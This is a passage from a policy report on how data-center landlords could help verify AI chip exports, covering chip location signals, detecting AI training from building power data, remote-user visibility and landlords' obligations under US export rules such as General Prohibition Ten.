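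The Department of Justice says surveillance cameras at the warehouse recorded one of the defendants and a broker preparing the replicas. Most data centers have many cameras, which can record for months, while an inspector sees a room for only a few hours. A landlord's stored footage could therefore be more useful to investigators than its staff's opinion of what is in the racks.

Data-center leases also feature in the case. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarizes the indictment, the manufacturer's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew. The defendants allegedly worked to lift the holds, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and managed access during audits. One of them also allegedly helped produce false lease agreements, to suggest that the buyer had enough data-center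 space for its servers. (Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor. It is not a defendant, and it says the alleged conduct broke its policies.)

A landlord could have checked those leases without entering a hall or reading a serial number. Assuming a round price of $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $2.5 billion buys about 6,250 servers, which would need about 64 MW at 10.2 kW each. That is more than three times the 18 MW lease in the Megaspeed case, and a landlord knows whether it has a tenant of that size. The manufacturer could have called the landlord named in each lease and asked whether the lease was real and how much power it covered. This would have failed only if the landlord was fictitious, part of the scheme or unwilling to discuss its customers.

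### What location signals can and cannot add

The alternative to inspecting chips is to have them report their location. In October 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, a study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the results in *Should We Track AI Chips?* She cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise stresses how uncertain such totals are, because they start from the schemes that investigators and journalists have found.

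The study compared five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and "pings", in which a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a two-millisecond round trip puts the chip within about 200 km of the server. Slow equipment along the route can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

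CSET judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Feldgoise and his colleagues then compared inspections and pings in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The study still recommends inspections to supplement pings, especially for following up on leads, and Feldgoise says pings have serious limitations.

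A landlord's dock records would probably not qualify as location verification by CSET's standard, because they resemble an inventory tool and depend on the honesty of whoever keeps them. A landlord could make physical inspections cheaper, though, because its staff are already in the building and might take an afternoon to count racks or read labels. But the tenant pays the landlord rent, so BIS would presumably want an outsider to repeat some of the counts.

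Landlords can also make up for some of the weaknesses of pings. CSET estimates that pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but Singapore and Johor Bahru, Malaysia, are closer together than that, and a ping can't pick out one data center in a cluster. A landlord knows which building and hall a chip is in, and often which rack. Pings also work only when a chip is switched on and connected, so they miss chips in crates and in data centers deliberately kept offline.

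A chip's location also doesn't identify who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or working for an intermediary with ties to China. A lease improves on location data by naming the company that rents the space, but a different company may be using the chips.

NVIDIA said on November 30, 2026, that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software, to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement. A company that runs its own chips in a leased hall is not a neocloud, so the requirement as announced would not apply to it.

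### When the records disagree

Each of these sources covers a different part of a chip's history, so comparing them can reveal more than any one of them alone. The maker's records show what it sold, the landlord's show what arrived and left, pings show which chips are running and roughly where, and an inspection shows what is in the racks on one day.

In this invented example, a tenant outside the United States declares 1,000 H100s in a leased hall. Six months later, BIS collects the following figures.

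| Source | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's sales records | 1,040 | 130 servers sold for this tenant |
| Tenant's declaration | 1,000 | 125 servers |
| Landlord's dock records | 936 | 125 servers in, 12 out for repair, 4 back |
| Landlord's power readings | About 930 | Peak load of 1.19 MW, with an error of roughly 15% either way |
| Location signals | 900 | Chips that answered from the right area |
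| Inspection | 936 | 117 servers counted and 25 opened, 2 with unexpected serial numbers |

Without the landlord, BIS would know from the sales records and pings that 140 chips were unaccounted for, but not where to start looking. The landlord's dock records split the 140 into three groups. Five servers, holding 40 chips, never reached the building. Another eight servers, holding 64 chips, left for repair and haven't returned. The remaining 36 chips should still be in the hall but aren't responding to pings.

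BIS can now put a specific question to each party. The distributor may be able to show that the five missing servers are spares in its warehouse. BIS can check whether the repair center has the other eight. In the hall, the inspector finds four servers switched off for maintenance and four failed chips in other machines, which accounts for all 36. The power readings can't confirm any of this, because their margin of error is larger than every number in the table.

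The servers are real and match the claimed model and number, but the two unexpected serial numbers show that at least two of them are not the ones the maker sold to this tenant. The repair center may have sent them as replacements. If it has no record of them, the tenant may have bought used servers to take the place of the originals, and BIS would want to know where the originals went.

In a real case, the maker's chip count might well be the least reliable figure. AI chips often change hands several times before they reach the user, as Tavenner notes, and the maker may know only its own buyer. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that NVIDIA reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other NVIDIA customers. He wants investigators to work with NVIDIA and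 all of its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centers. Two days before McGuire's piece, senators pressed NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for the Megaspeed number and didn't get it. The landlords of those data centers could at least supply delivery dates and server counts.

Researchers have proposed better records for checking serial numbers. The think tank CNAS (2025) suggested that BIS require a notification whenever controlled AI chips are exported, re-exported or change owners, which it says BIS could do under its existing powers. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining ping-style checks with a central chip registry. If either existed, a landlord could report the serial numbers on arriving servers, and BIS could look for mismatches without showing the landlord any maker's confidential sales data. BIS's resources are extremely constrained,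 according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, so software would have to do most of the matching.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of verification compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. By July 2026, lawmakers were moving to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval the three bills needed to join the package (Faisal, 2026, *US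 Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). On December 5, McGuire wrote that Congress was likely to pass three export-control measures by the end of the year. The Chip Security Act is not yet law, and its final wording could differ from the committee version.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. That version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), defines a chip security mechanism broadly enough to include "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the end user's approved destination. Pings are another option, and the Commerce Department would decide which to require. For a tenant in a leased hall, the approved destination is the landlord's building. An auditor would need the landlord to open the building and the tenant to open the cage, so both might have to add a right of entry to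 their contract.

The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says the audit option protects data centers kept offline, where pings can't work. But the word "inventories" leaves unclear how strict the audit must be. If an auditor must count the chips on site, the audit is a physical inspection, which CSET accepts. If a list from the tenant's own inventory software is enough, the audit would use a method that CSET found insecure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the drafted options as facility inspections, company attestations or pings. An attestation without an inspection would be even weaker than a software list.

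Industry opposition has focused on pings. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do it, but never put that in writing. NVIDIA's own Fleet Intelligence requirement has since weakened the objection, at least for software that reports which country a chip is in.

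Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, also wants the Commerce Department to move much faster. The committee text gives the department up to a year to require a mechanism, compared with 180 days in the original bill, and improved mechanisms might not become mandatory for about four years. A year may not be that slow for the basic mechanism, since Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* counts measures that take about a year to set up as near-term. The text also requires a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. In the example above, the 36 silent chips could trigger such a report if nobody explained them in time. Another provision lets the department keep a record of every exported advanced chip's location and end user. Rehman thinks this should be mandatory, and without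 such a record BIS would have little to compare a landlord's figures with.

She mainly criticizes the word "periodic". A company that knows when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment out beforehand, so she argues for adding random or very short-notice visits to the scheduled ones, as in nuclear inspections. The New York indictment supports her, since it describes people preparing a warehouse for an inspection they knew about. A landlord's records can make such preparation harder to hide. If a tenant was missing eight servers and borrowed eight from another hall for the audit, it would have to bring them in through the dock shortly before the visit and send them out soon after. An auditor who asked for three months of dock records as well as a tour would probably notice, as long as the landlord had kept the records and wasn't helping the tenant.

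## Can a landlord tell what the chips are doing, or for whom?

A landlord could count every chip and match every serial number without knowing what the chips are for. They might be training a model for a company in China or answering customers' questions for a local bank. With a fast power meter, a landlord could probably notice a large training run if the tenant did nothing to smooth its power use. But the landlord can't tell from the meter or the network cables which model the tenant is running, what the model is for, or who is using it remotely.

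### What a cloud provider knows and a landlord doesn't

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the first systematic account of what cloud companies can learn about their customers' workloads. It draws on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on interviews with six companies. The table compares its findings with what a landlord would know under a typical colocation contract.

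| Information | Cloud provider | Landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Account identity | Each customer's name, payment details, IP addresses and access times | The company that signed the lease, and the people who enter the building |
| Chip-hours | Exact, because the provider bills for them | An upper limit, from the estimated number of chips and the time since they arrived |
| Chip utilization | Available from the chips' own counters, which some providers collect | A rough guess from the power draw |
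| Traffic between machines | Measurable on the provider's own network | Nothing, because the tenant runs this network |
| External traffic | Metered, and sometimes billed | Only what passes through the landlord's own network equipment |
| Code and data | Not normally collected | Nothing |

Whether a landlord knows less than a cloud provider about who is using the chips depends on the tenant. If a company runs its own chips in a leased hall, the landlord knows the company's name, just as a cloud provider would. If the tenant is a neocloud, the landlord knows only the neocloud, which keeps its customers' accounts in its own database. Heim and colleagues point out that cloud customers can also fake much of the information they give.

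A landlord bills for power instead of chip-hours, but it can still estimate how much computing a tenant could have done. Heim and colleagues call this a theoretical compute budget:

C = N × s × t × m

N is the number of chips, s is the peak speed of each, t is the time and m is the share of peak speed that the software achieves. In the 18 MW hall with 14,100 H100s, s is about 10^15 calculations per second in the 16-bit number formats common in training. If m is 34%, as in an example from Heim and colleagues, the hall can do about 3.7 × 10^25 calculations in 90 days. A US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 calculations. This hall would take about eight months to do that many, so a tenant that moved in three months ago has probably not completed a run that large there. The landlord couldn't tell whether the tenant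 had used the chips for one large run, many small ones or no training at all.

Power readings are a poor substitute for a chip's own record of how heavily it has been used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much the energy per calculation varies on NVIDIA's A100 GPUs. This energy depends on the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage, all of which the tenant controls. A tenant could run its declared work in an energy-saving way and use the saved energy for hidden work, leaving the meter's total unchanged.

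In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 116% of what the machine could do in the whole period in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format, such as 8-bit integers, which an A100 processes at twice its 16-bit speed. An operator might not manage to combine all the extremes this case assumes, but a schedule with a matching energy total still hid at least 41%. An inspector with extra powers, such as re-running the declared work under the same conditions, could reduce the figure to about 6%. A landlord has no such powers, and its tenants don't declare their workloads to it.

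Traffic between machines would help a landlord recognize training, because chips that train a model together exchange data in regular patterns. In a leased hall, though, the tenant owns the switches, so the landlord's staff can see only the cables.

Even a cloud provider can't verify the details of a workload, such as which data a customer trained on, without seeing code or data. Heim and colleagues found that providers avoid looking at either unless the customer agrees, the law compels them or the cluster needs maintenance. Heim and colleagues hoped confidential computing might help, which uses a sealed-off part of the chip to let a customer prove one fact about its work while keeping the rest secret. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposed the same approach a year later.

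Researchers have made more progress on the simpler task of recognizing training. Heim and colleagues cited earlier classifiers with 95% accuracy and worried that a 5% error rate could be too high if a mistake meant a false report to a regulator. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine readings a second from the chips' built-in sensors, including power, temperature and memory use. Across about 160 workloads on nine GPU models, their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy, without access to code or data. It mislabelled about 3% of the other runs as training. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises, which were new to the classifier.

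A landlord can't use this method without the tenant's cooperation, because the readings come from software on the tenant's servers. A tenant that agreed to share the readings could still falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that when the suspect runs the hardware, their method works only if the chips themselves prevent tampering.

### Why training makes power rise and fall together

The landlord's own evidence comes from the tenant's power draw, which follows a distinctive pattern during large training runs. Thousands of GPUs work through the training data in short rounds. Each GPU first computes on its own share of the data at close to maximum power. The GPUs then combine their results over the network so that they all start the next round with the same updated model. They have little to compute during this exchange, and their power draw can fall close to idle. No GPU can start the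 next round early, so power draw rises and falls in step across the whole cluster. Pauses to save a copy of the model cause further dips.

Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), who worked at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, had access to production data that outsiders rarely get. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* reports their measurements from a large training job on racks of H100s. The power fluctuations were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or one cycle every third of a second to five seconds. In extreme cases, a single data center's power draw can swing by tens of megawatts. Utilities worry about these swings because long transmission lines and the shafts of large generators can resonate at similar frequencies.

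Serving users, called inference, "does not create similar electrical patterns" to training, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). Requests arrive at different times and vary in length, so one server's peak often coincides with another's dip, and total power use follows demand. An earlier study of cloud data centers, cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, found that inference left about 21% headroom for extra servers on the same power supply, while training left only about 3% because all the servers peaked together.

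### Recognizing workloads from power readings

Several groups have tried to use such differences to tell what a machine is running. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) used a real rack meter to record the power use of 36 machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory 120 times a second. They ran 12 scientific programs but excluded two from scoring because they finished too quickly. With one program on the rack at a time, their classifier identified six of the remaining ten well, but it often confused programs whose power use was steady. Accuracy fell when they added the power traces of other programs, though some programs that used much of the rack remained easy to recognize. The machines had ordinary processors instead of GPUs, and the researchers didn't test attempts to hide a program.

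Experiments on AI chips have used much faster sensors placed much closer to the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 GPU and recorded the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model at the end of a round. The four methods they tried for disguising this dip cut training speed by 28 to 69%.

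Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used one H200, but recorded the work that the operator had declared and flagged everything else, rather than teaching software what training looks like. The method caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. But it needs honest reference recordings from the same chip. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one of the disguised training runs completely. A landlord could use this approach only if the tenant declared its work and let someone attach probes to its servers.

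Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, moved the test to the building's power supply, but only in simulation. Their software looks for the rhythm that training creates in the power draw, roughly one cycle a second, and tracks it as it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This experiment is the most relevant to landlords but has the weakest physical evidence. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but the researchers designed the simulated inference themselves and haven't checked it against real power data.

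| Experiment | Where the readings came from | Readings per second | Workloads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copos and Peisert | Real rack meter | 120 | 12 scientific programs, 10 of them scored | 6 identified well |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Software on the servers | 1 | About 160, on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy at recognizing training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cables of one GPU | 10 million | 17 language models and 25 other workloads | 97% accuracy across three classes |
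| Kimpson | Power cables of one GPU | About 200,000 | 62 runs, mostly of one small language model | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated building meter | 20 (2 was enough) | Training or inference, with smaller jobs in the background | At least 96% of undisguised training runs detected |

The accuracy achieved on one GPU doesn't carry over to a building, because the sensors pick up different signals. A probe on the GPU's cables can register power changes that happen thousands of times a second, but the power supplies and wiring between the GPU and the building's meter tend to smooth these out. The meter would instead pick up the slow rhythm of many chips' power rising and falling together. That rhythm is barely present on one chip. When Kimpson and colleagues measured a single A100, it changed the chip's power by only about 0.4%.

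### What a landlord's meter would pick up

The simulated detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, it detected only about a third of training runs, and at one every two seconds it did no better than chance. Each of Equinix's 15-minute readings spans about 900 cycles of a typical run, so it can't show the rhythm. Meta's rack readings, taken every few seconds, are also too slow, and each is averaged over a full second, according to Ardestani and colleagues.

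A landlord could install a faster meter and may have an engineering reason to. Choukse and colleagues recommend that data centers continuously monitor their power for dangerous frequencies so they can slow down or disconnect machines in time. Such a system would collect nearly the same data as one built to detect training.

Slow power readings might still hint at what the chips are doing. A hall that serves users in one region should draw less power at night, while a training run can hold the same average for weeks and then stop abruptly. But a flat load is weak evidence of training, because a tenant may have customers in many time zones or fill the quiet hours with other jobs, and cryptocurrency mining also draws steady power.

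In the simulations, the detector still found the main training run when other work in the hall made up four-fifths of the AI load, because a regular rhythm stands out against irregular noise. A neocloud's hall would be harder, since several customers may be training at once. The detector could pick up a rhythm there without showing which customer's run produced it or how large that run was.

Some permitted work has a rhythm as well. Kimpson and colleagues give the example of large-batch inference, such as running thousands of test questions through a model, and they also found that a GPU's own power controls can cause a similar cycle. A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period means about three false alarms a day in a hall that never trains a large model. In simulated halls, combining a whole day's readings cut the rate to roughly one false alarm per thousand days, but real halls may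 behave differently.

A tenant that knows about the meter can make the rhythm harder to detect by varying the amount of work in each round. With the best version of this trick, 13% of simulated day-long runs escaped detection. In a small training experiment, the same trick required 93% more computing to reach the same result, so hiding a large run this way would be expensive.

Power smoothing done for ordinary engineering reasons is probably a bigger obstacle than deliberate evasion. Utilities may limit how much and how quickly a data center's load can change. Choukse and colleagues describe software that gives GPUs extra calculations during pauses in computation, GPU controls that keep power above a minimum, and energy storage in the rack that charges during the pauses and discharges while the chips compute.

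Companies already use some of these methods. Meta's software can add nearly 800 watts of artificial load to each GB200 while slowing the real work by less than 3%. Ardestani and colleagues report that it removed the training pulses on a region-scale cluster. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes similar software, which the company uses to stay within "facility and grid requirements". Oracle leases its data centers, so it is a large tenant smoothing its power in other companies' buildings. NVIDIA includes smoothing and energy storage in its GB300 racks, according to its *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*.

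Landlords also benefit when tenants smooth their power use, because large swings strain the landlords' transformers and backup systems. But a landlord that required smoothing would lose much of its evidence of training.

Smoothing may still leave a faint rhythm in the power draw. The GB200's built-in controls allow swings of at least 20% of the chip's rated power, according to Choukse and colleagues. In the simulations, raising the power during the pauses didn't hide any runs from the detector, but nobody has published such a test on a real cluster with smoothing like Meta's. A large enough energy store could flatten the load entirely, and an inspector would then need a second meter between the store and the chips. If the store is inside the rack, that meter would have to go on the tenant's equipment, beyond the socket where the landlord's wiring ends.

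### What the network connections show

Landlords that sell network connections may also learn which networks a tenant exchanges data with, depending on the type of connection. With a cross-connect, the landlord knows who is at each end of the cable and when its staff installed it, but normally doesn't measure the traffic. A landlord that sells internet access, or runs an exchange where networks pass traffic to one another, has equipment on the connection that can count the data and may be able to record the network addresses at both ends. The landlord generally can't read the content, because most tenants encrypt their traffic. If the tenant buys internet service from an outside carrier, the carrier has these records instead.

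Low external traffic alone doesn't show whether a hall is being used for training or inference. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to exchange little data with the outside world, so a busy hall with little external traffic might be training a model. But serving text can also require little traffic. If 10,000 GPUs each produce 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at about four bytes per token, the hall produces 40 megabytes of text a second, which would fit on a single one-gigabit connection. Formatting can multiply that many times over, and images and video need far more.

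Copying a finished model out of the building would cause a short burst of traffic. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could carry in under three minutes. A landlord that measured traffic volume might notice the burst, but a routine backup could look the same.

Heim and colleagues describe an EU directive that already requires owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT capacity to report their energy use and their incoming and outgoing data traffic to regulators. The purpose is environmental, and a total for a whole data center would not show which tenant sent the data or where it went.

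### Why remote users stay out of sight

Network addresses rarely identify the person using the chips. In the earlier example, a start-up rents a neocloud's chips through a large cloud company. The start-up's work probably reaches the hall through the cloud company's network, so a landlord that recorded every address would mostly see the cloud company's addresses. A user who connects directly can use a virtual private network (VPN), which passes on the traffic under its own address, so someone in Shanghai could appear to be in Singapore.

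The neocloud knows more because its customers must have accounts and pay. But in this example its customer is the cloud company, and only the cloud company has the start-up's account. If the start-up is a front for someone else, even the cloud company's records may be wrong.

A model's purpose is even harder to establish. Two training runs with the same power draw and traffic could produce a model for a hospital and a model for an army. Even a perfect classifier would label both only as "training", and telling them apart would require knowledge of the data or the customer. Export rules on remote use can depend on who the user is and what the model is for, so a landlord's measurements can't show whether a tenant is breaking those rules. The landlord could ask the tenant for a list of its customers, but would have almost no information of its own to check it against.

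## What do export rules already require of landlords?

US export law requires far less of a landlord than of the company that ships the chips. Under the general rules, a landlord doesn't have to count its tenants' chips or report them to BIS, but it may not keep housing chips it knows were exported illegally. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, also requires "data centers" to investigate their customers. This duty clearly applies to companies that rent out computing, but less clearly to companies that sell only space and power.

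### General Prohibition Ten

Most of the EAR's ten general prohibitions concern sending an item to a place or a person without a license, which a landlord rarely does. Under General Prohibition Ten, however, nobody may sell, buy, finance, store, use, move, dispose of or "otherwise service" an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur.

The prohibition applies to foreign companies as well as American ones, because it depends on whether the item is subject to US controls. Factories in Taiwan make most of NVIDIA's advanced chips, but the EAR still cover those chips under the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology.

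A retail landlord that keeps a tenant's servers in its building is probably storing them, and a technician who replaces a failed GPU is certainly servicing one. It is less clear whether supplying power and cooling is covered. A wholesale landlord could argue that it supplies only electricity and cold water, and that the tenant stores its own machines in a hall it rents and locks. Relying on that argument would be risky because "otherwise service" is broad and BIS itself has used the words "storage" and "servicing" to describe what data-center operators do with chips.

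Suppose a company in Malaysia whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai installs 1,000 H100s in a leased hall. The exporter needed a license but never applied for one. A landlord that believes the tenant is a local company doesn't break General Prohibition Ten by housing the chips. If BIS then writes to the landlord about the parent and the missing license, the landlord has to stop housing them.

A landlord cannot easily stop, because the prohibition also covers moving and disposing of the item. Moving the servers out may be a second violation, and if the landlord only cuts the power, it is still storing them. Section 764.5 of the EAR lets companies ask BIS for permission to take otherwise prohibited actions, and the landlord would be wise to ask before touching the machines. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and BIS can also impose large civil penalties.

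A chip's model name can be enough to signal a possible export violation. In May 2025, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips without BIS's permission risked breaching General Prohibition Ten, because the chips were probably designed or made in violation of US rules. A landlord therefore has more reason to worry if its technicians see Ascend servers in a rack than if they see NVIDIA servers, which most tenants have bought legally.

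General Prohibition Ten requires only the last of the three things an enforcement point must do. It can force a landlord to cut off a tenant, but it doesn't require the landlord to look for violations, and reporting them to BIS is voluntary.

### What counts as knowledge

Part 772 of the EAR defines "knowledge" to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer this awareness if a person consciously disregarded facts they knew or willfully avoided learning the facts.

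In its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS reminds companies transferring chips that they may not "self-blind" to avoid license requirements. A landlord usually doesn't transfer chips, but willful avoidance counts toward its knowledge too. If a salesperson advised a prospective tenant to leave its parent company off the application, or a manager told the security desk to stop passing on reports of crates leaving at night, the landlord could hardly claim ignorance later.

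A landlord doesn't self-blind merely by owning a slow power meter. Under BIS's general know-your-customer guidance, a supplement to the EAR, exporters need not check a customer's statements unless there are red flags or a specific rule requires it. A landlord can reasonably expect no stricter treatment. How BIS or a court would weigh particular facts is uncertain, but the definition suggests roughly the following.

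| What the landlord learns | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The tenant's racks draw 130 kW each | None, because most dense racks are legal |
| A newspaper links the tenant to smuggling | A red flag, and a reason to ask the tenant questions |
| The tenant refuses to name its ultimate parent | A stronger red flag, especially after the newspaper report |
| Servers sent "for repair" go to a freight forwarder in Hong Kong and never return | Possibly awareness of a high probability |
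| BIS names the chips and the missing license in a letter | Knowledge, in practice |

The definition gives landlords a mixed incentive. A landlord that records every serial number is more likely to discover a violation, and then have to act on it, than one that keeps only invoices and badge records. The law bars landlords from shutting out information that would normally reach them but does little to make them collect more.

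American landlords also face a separate restriction on "U.S. persons", who may need a license to support certain activities even if they never handle a controlled item. In the policy statement, BIS applies this restriction to performing "any contract, service, or employment" that may assist in training AI models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. A lease is a contract, so this wording could cover one. But the restriction applies only if the landlord knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A landlord would normally learn this only from the tenant or the government.

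A landlord's Malaysian subsidiary is not a U.S. person under the EAR, but an American citizen who manages it is. The rules could therefore bar some of a U.S. company's staff from working on a contract at a foreign data center while allowing their local colleagues to do so.

### What BIS tells chip suppliers to check

BIS published its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) on May 13, 2025, the same day as the policy statement. The guidance lists 11 red flags and seven checks for companies that supply AI chips. It places no duty on landlords, but several of the checks depend on what a landlord knows.

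One red flag is a data center that "does not or cannot affirm" that it has the power, cooling or floor space to run the chips on order. BIS also recommends that suppliers ask the data center to attest in writing that the end user is authorized to operate there and that the site can run the type of server in question. Ideally, suppliers should also visit the site or have an independent auditor confirm the attestation.

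In a leased building, the landlord is the right company to sign the attestation, because it knows who has a lease, how many kilowatts the lease covers and whether the hall can cool 130 kW racks. But BIS asks only for an attestation "from the data center", and a neocloud may well describe itself as the data center. If the neocloud signs, the supplier has heard only from its own customer. The false leases alleged in the New York indictment illustrate the risk of relying on the customer alone.

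The attestation doesn't cover how many chips arrived, whether they stayed or who uses them over the network, so a landlord can sign it honestly for a tenant that later smuggles the chips to China. The landlord should still be careful with the wording, because the EAR separately forbid false or misleading statements made in connection with an export, including statements that reach BIS through someone else.

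BIS wants suppliers to give extra scrutiny to data centers that can power at least 10 MW of servers containing advanced chips. By the estimates used earlier, 10 MW could run about 7,000 H100s including their network and storage, or about 5,500 GB200s counting only the racks. The threshold applies to the whole data center rather than to each lease, so a tenant that rents 2 MW in a 40 MW building could attract scrutiny, while a 5 MW building with the same tenant would fall below the threshold.

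Another red flag is poorly suited to colocation. BIS tells suppliers to be wary of a customer that is "co-located with" a company on a US government restriction list, or whose address is similar to that company's. This makes sense when ten shell companies share a mailbox in an office suite, but hundreds of unrelated companies can share a large retail data center, and a single listed tenant would put all of them under suspicion. A landlord could clear most of them by confirming that their leases and cages are separate.

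Suppliers should also check whether a neocloud can affirm that its users are not headquartered in China, and obtain an attestation that it isn't providing chips for training models on behalf of companies from D:5 countries or Macau. These questions concern remote users, so the landlord can't usefully add to the neocloud's answers.

### The assurance of May 2026

A year later, BIS clarified an older rule in a way that could have made many data-center operators' ordinary work illegal. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company's data center is elsewhere. For the most powerful chips, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, moved this requirement to another part of the EAR in January 2025. In May 2025, the Trump administration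 announced it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and companies asked whether the older requirement still applied.

BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026, that its license requirements for advanced chips extend to D5 countries and Macau (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring says this ended an ambiguity created by the retreat from the Diffusion Rule (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). Holland & Knight (2026), also a law firm, lists the chips covered, which include both the most powerful class of accelerator and a less powerful one.

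Some exporters had presumably shipped chips without a license during that year of uncertainty, and the chips were now running in leased halls outside China. A landlord that knew its tenant had a Chinese parent could conclude from the guidance that a violation had probably occurred. General Prohibition Ten would then forbid the landlord to store or service the chips.

BIS has said in a single sentence that, until further notice, its guidance does not require "bona fide operators of data centers" whose activities otherwise comply with the EAR to cease the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of advanced chips. General Prohibition Ten lists all four activities in slightly different words, so BIS seems to have written the sentence with that prohibition in mind. It would have had less reason to include storage and servicing if it thought only the chips' owners were at risk.

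The assurance is limited. BIS doesn't define "bona fide" in the guidance, and "ongoing" fits chips already in the hall better than a delivery due next month. The assurance also protects an operator only from having to stop "because of this guidance". If a landlord learns from a tenant's email that someone lied to the exporter about the parent company, the assurance may not help, because the landlord's knowledge comes from the email, not the guidance.

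The license requirement applies only outside the United States. A landlord in Virginia can house chips for a Chinese company's American subsidiary without anyone exporting anything. The landlord would have to consider General Prohibition Ten if it learned that the tenant was about to ship the servers abroad without a license.

### The November 2026 rule

None of this stopped companies in China from renting chips elsewhere. In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that US controls therefore didn't bar data centers from serving customers in countries where the chips could not be shipped. The November rule narrows this position. BIS still regulates the chips, but it now considers whom they will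 serve.

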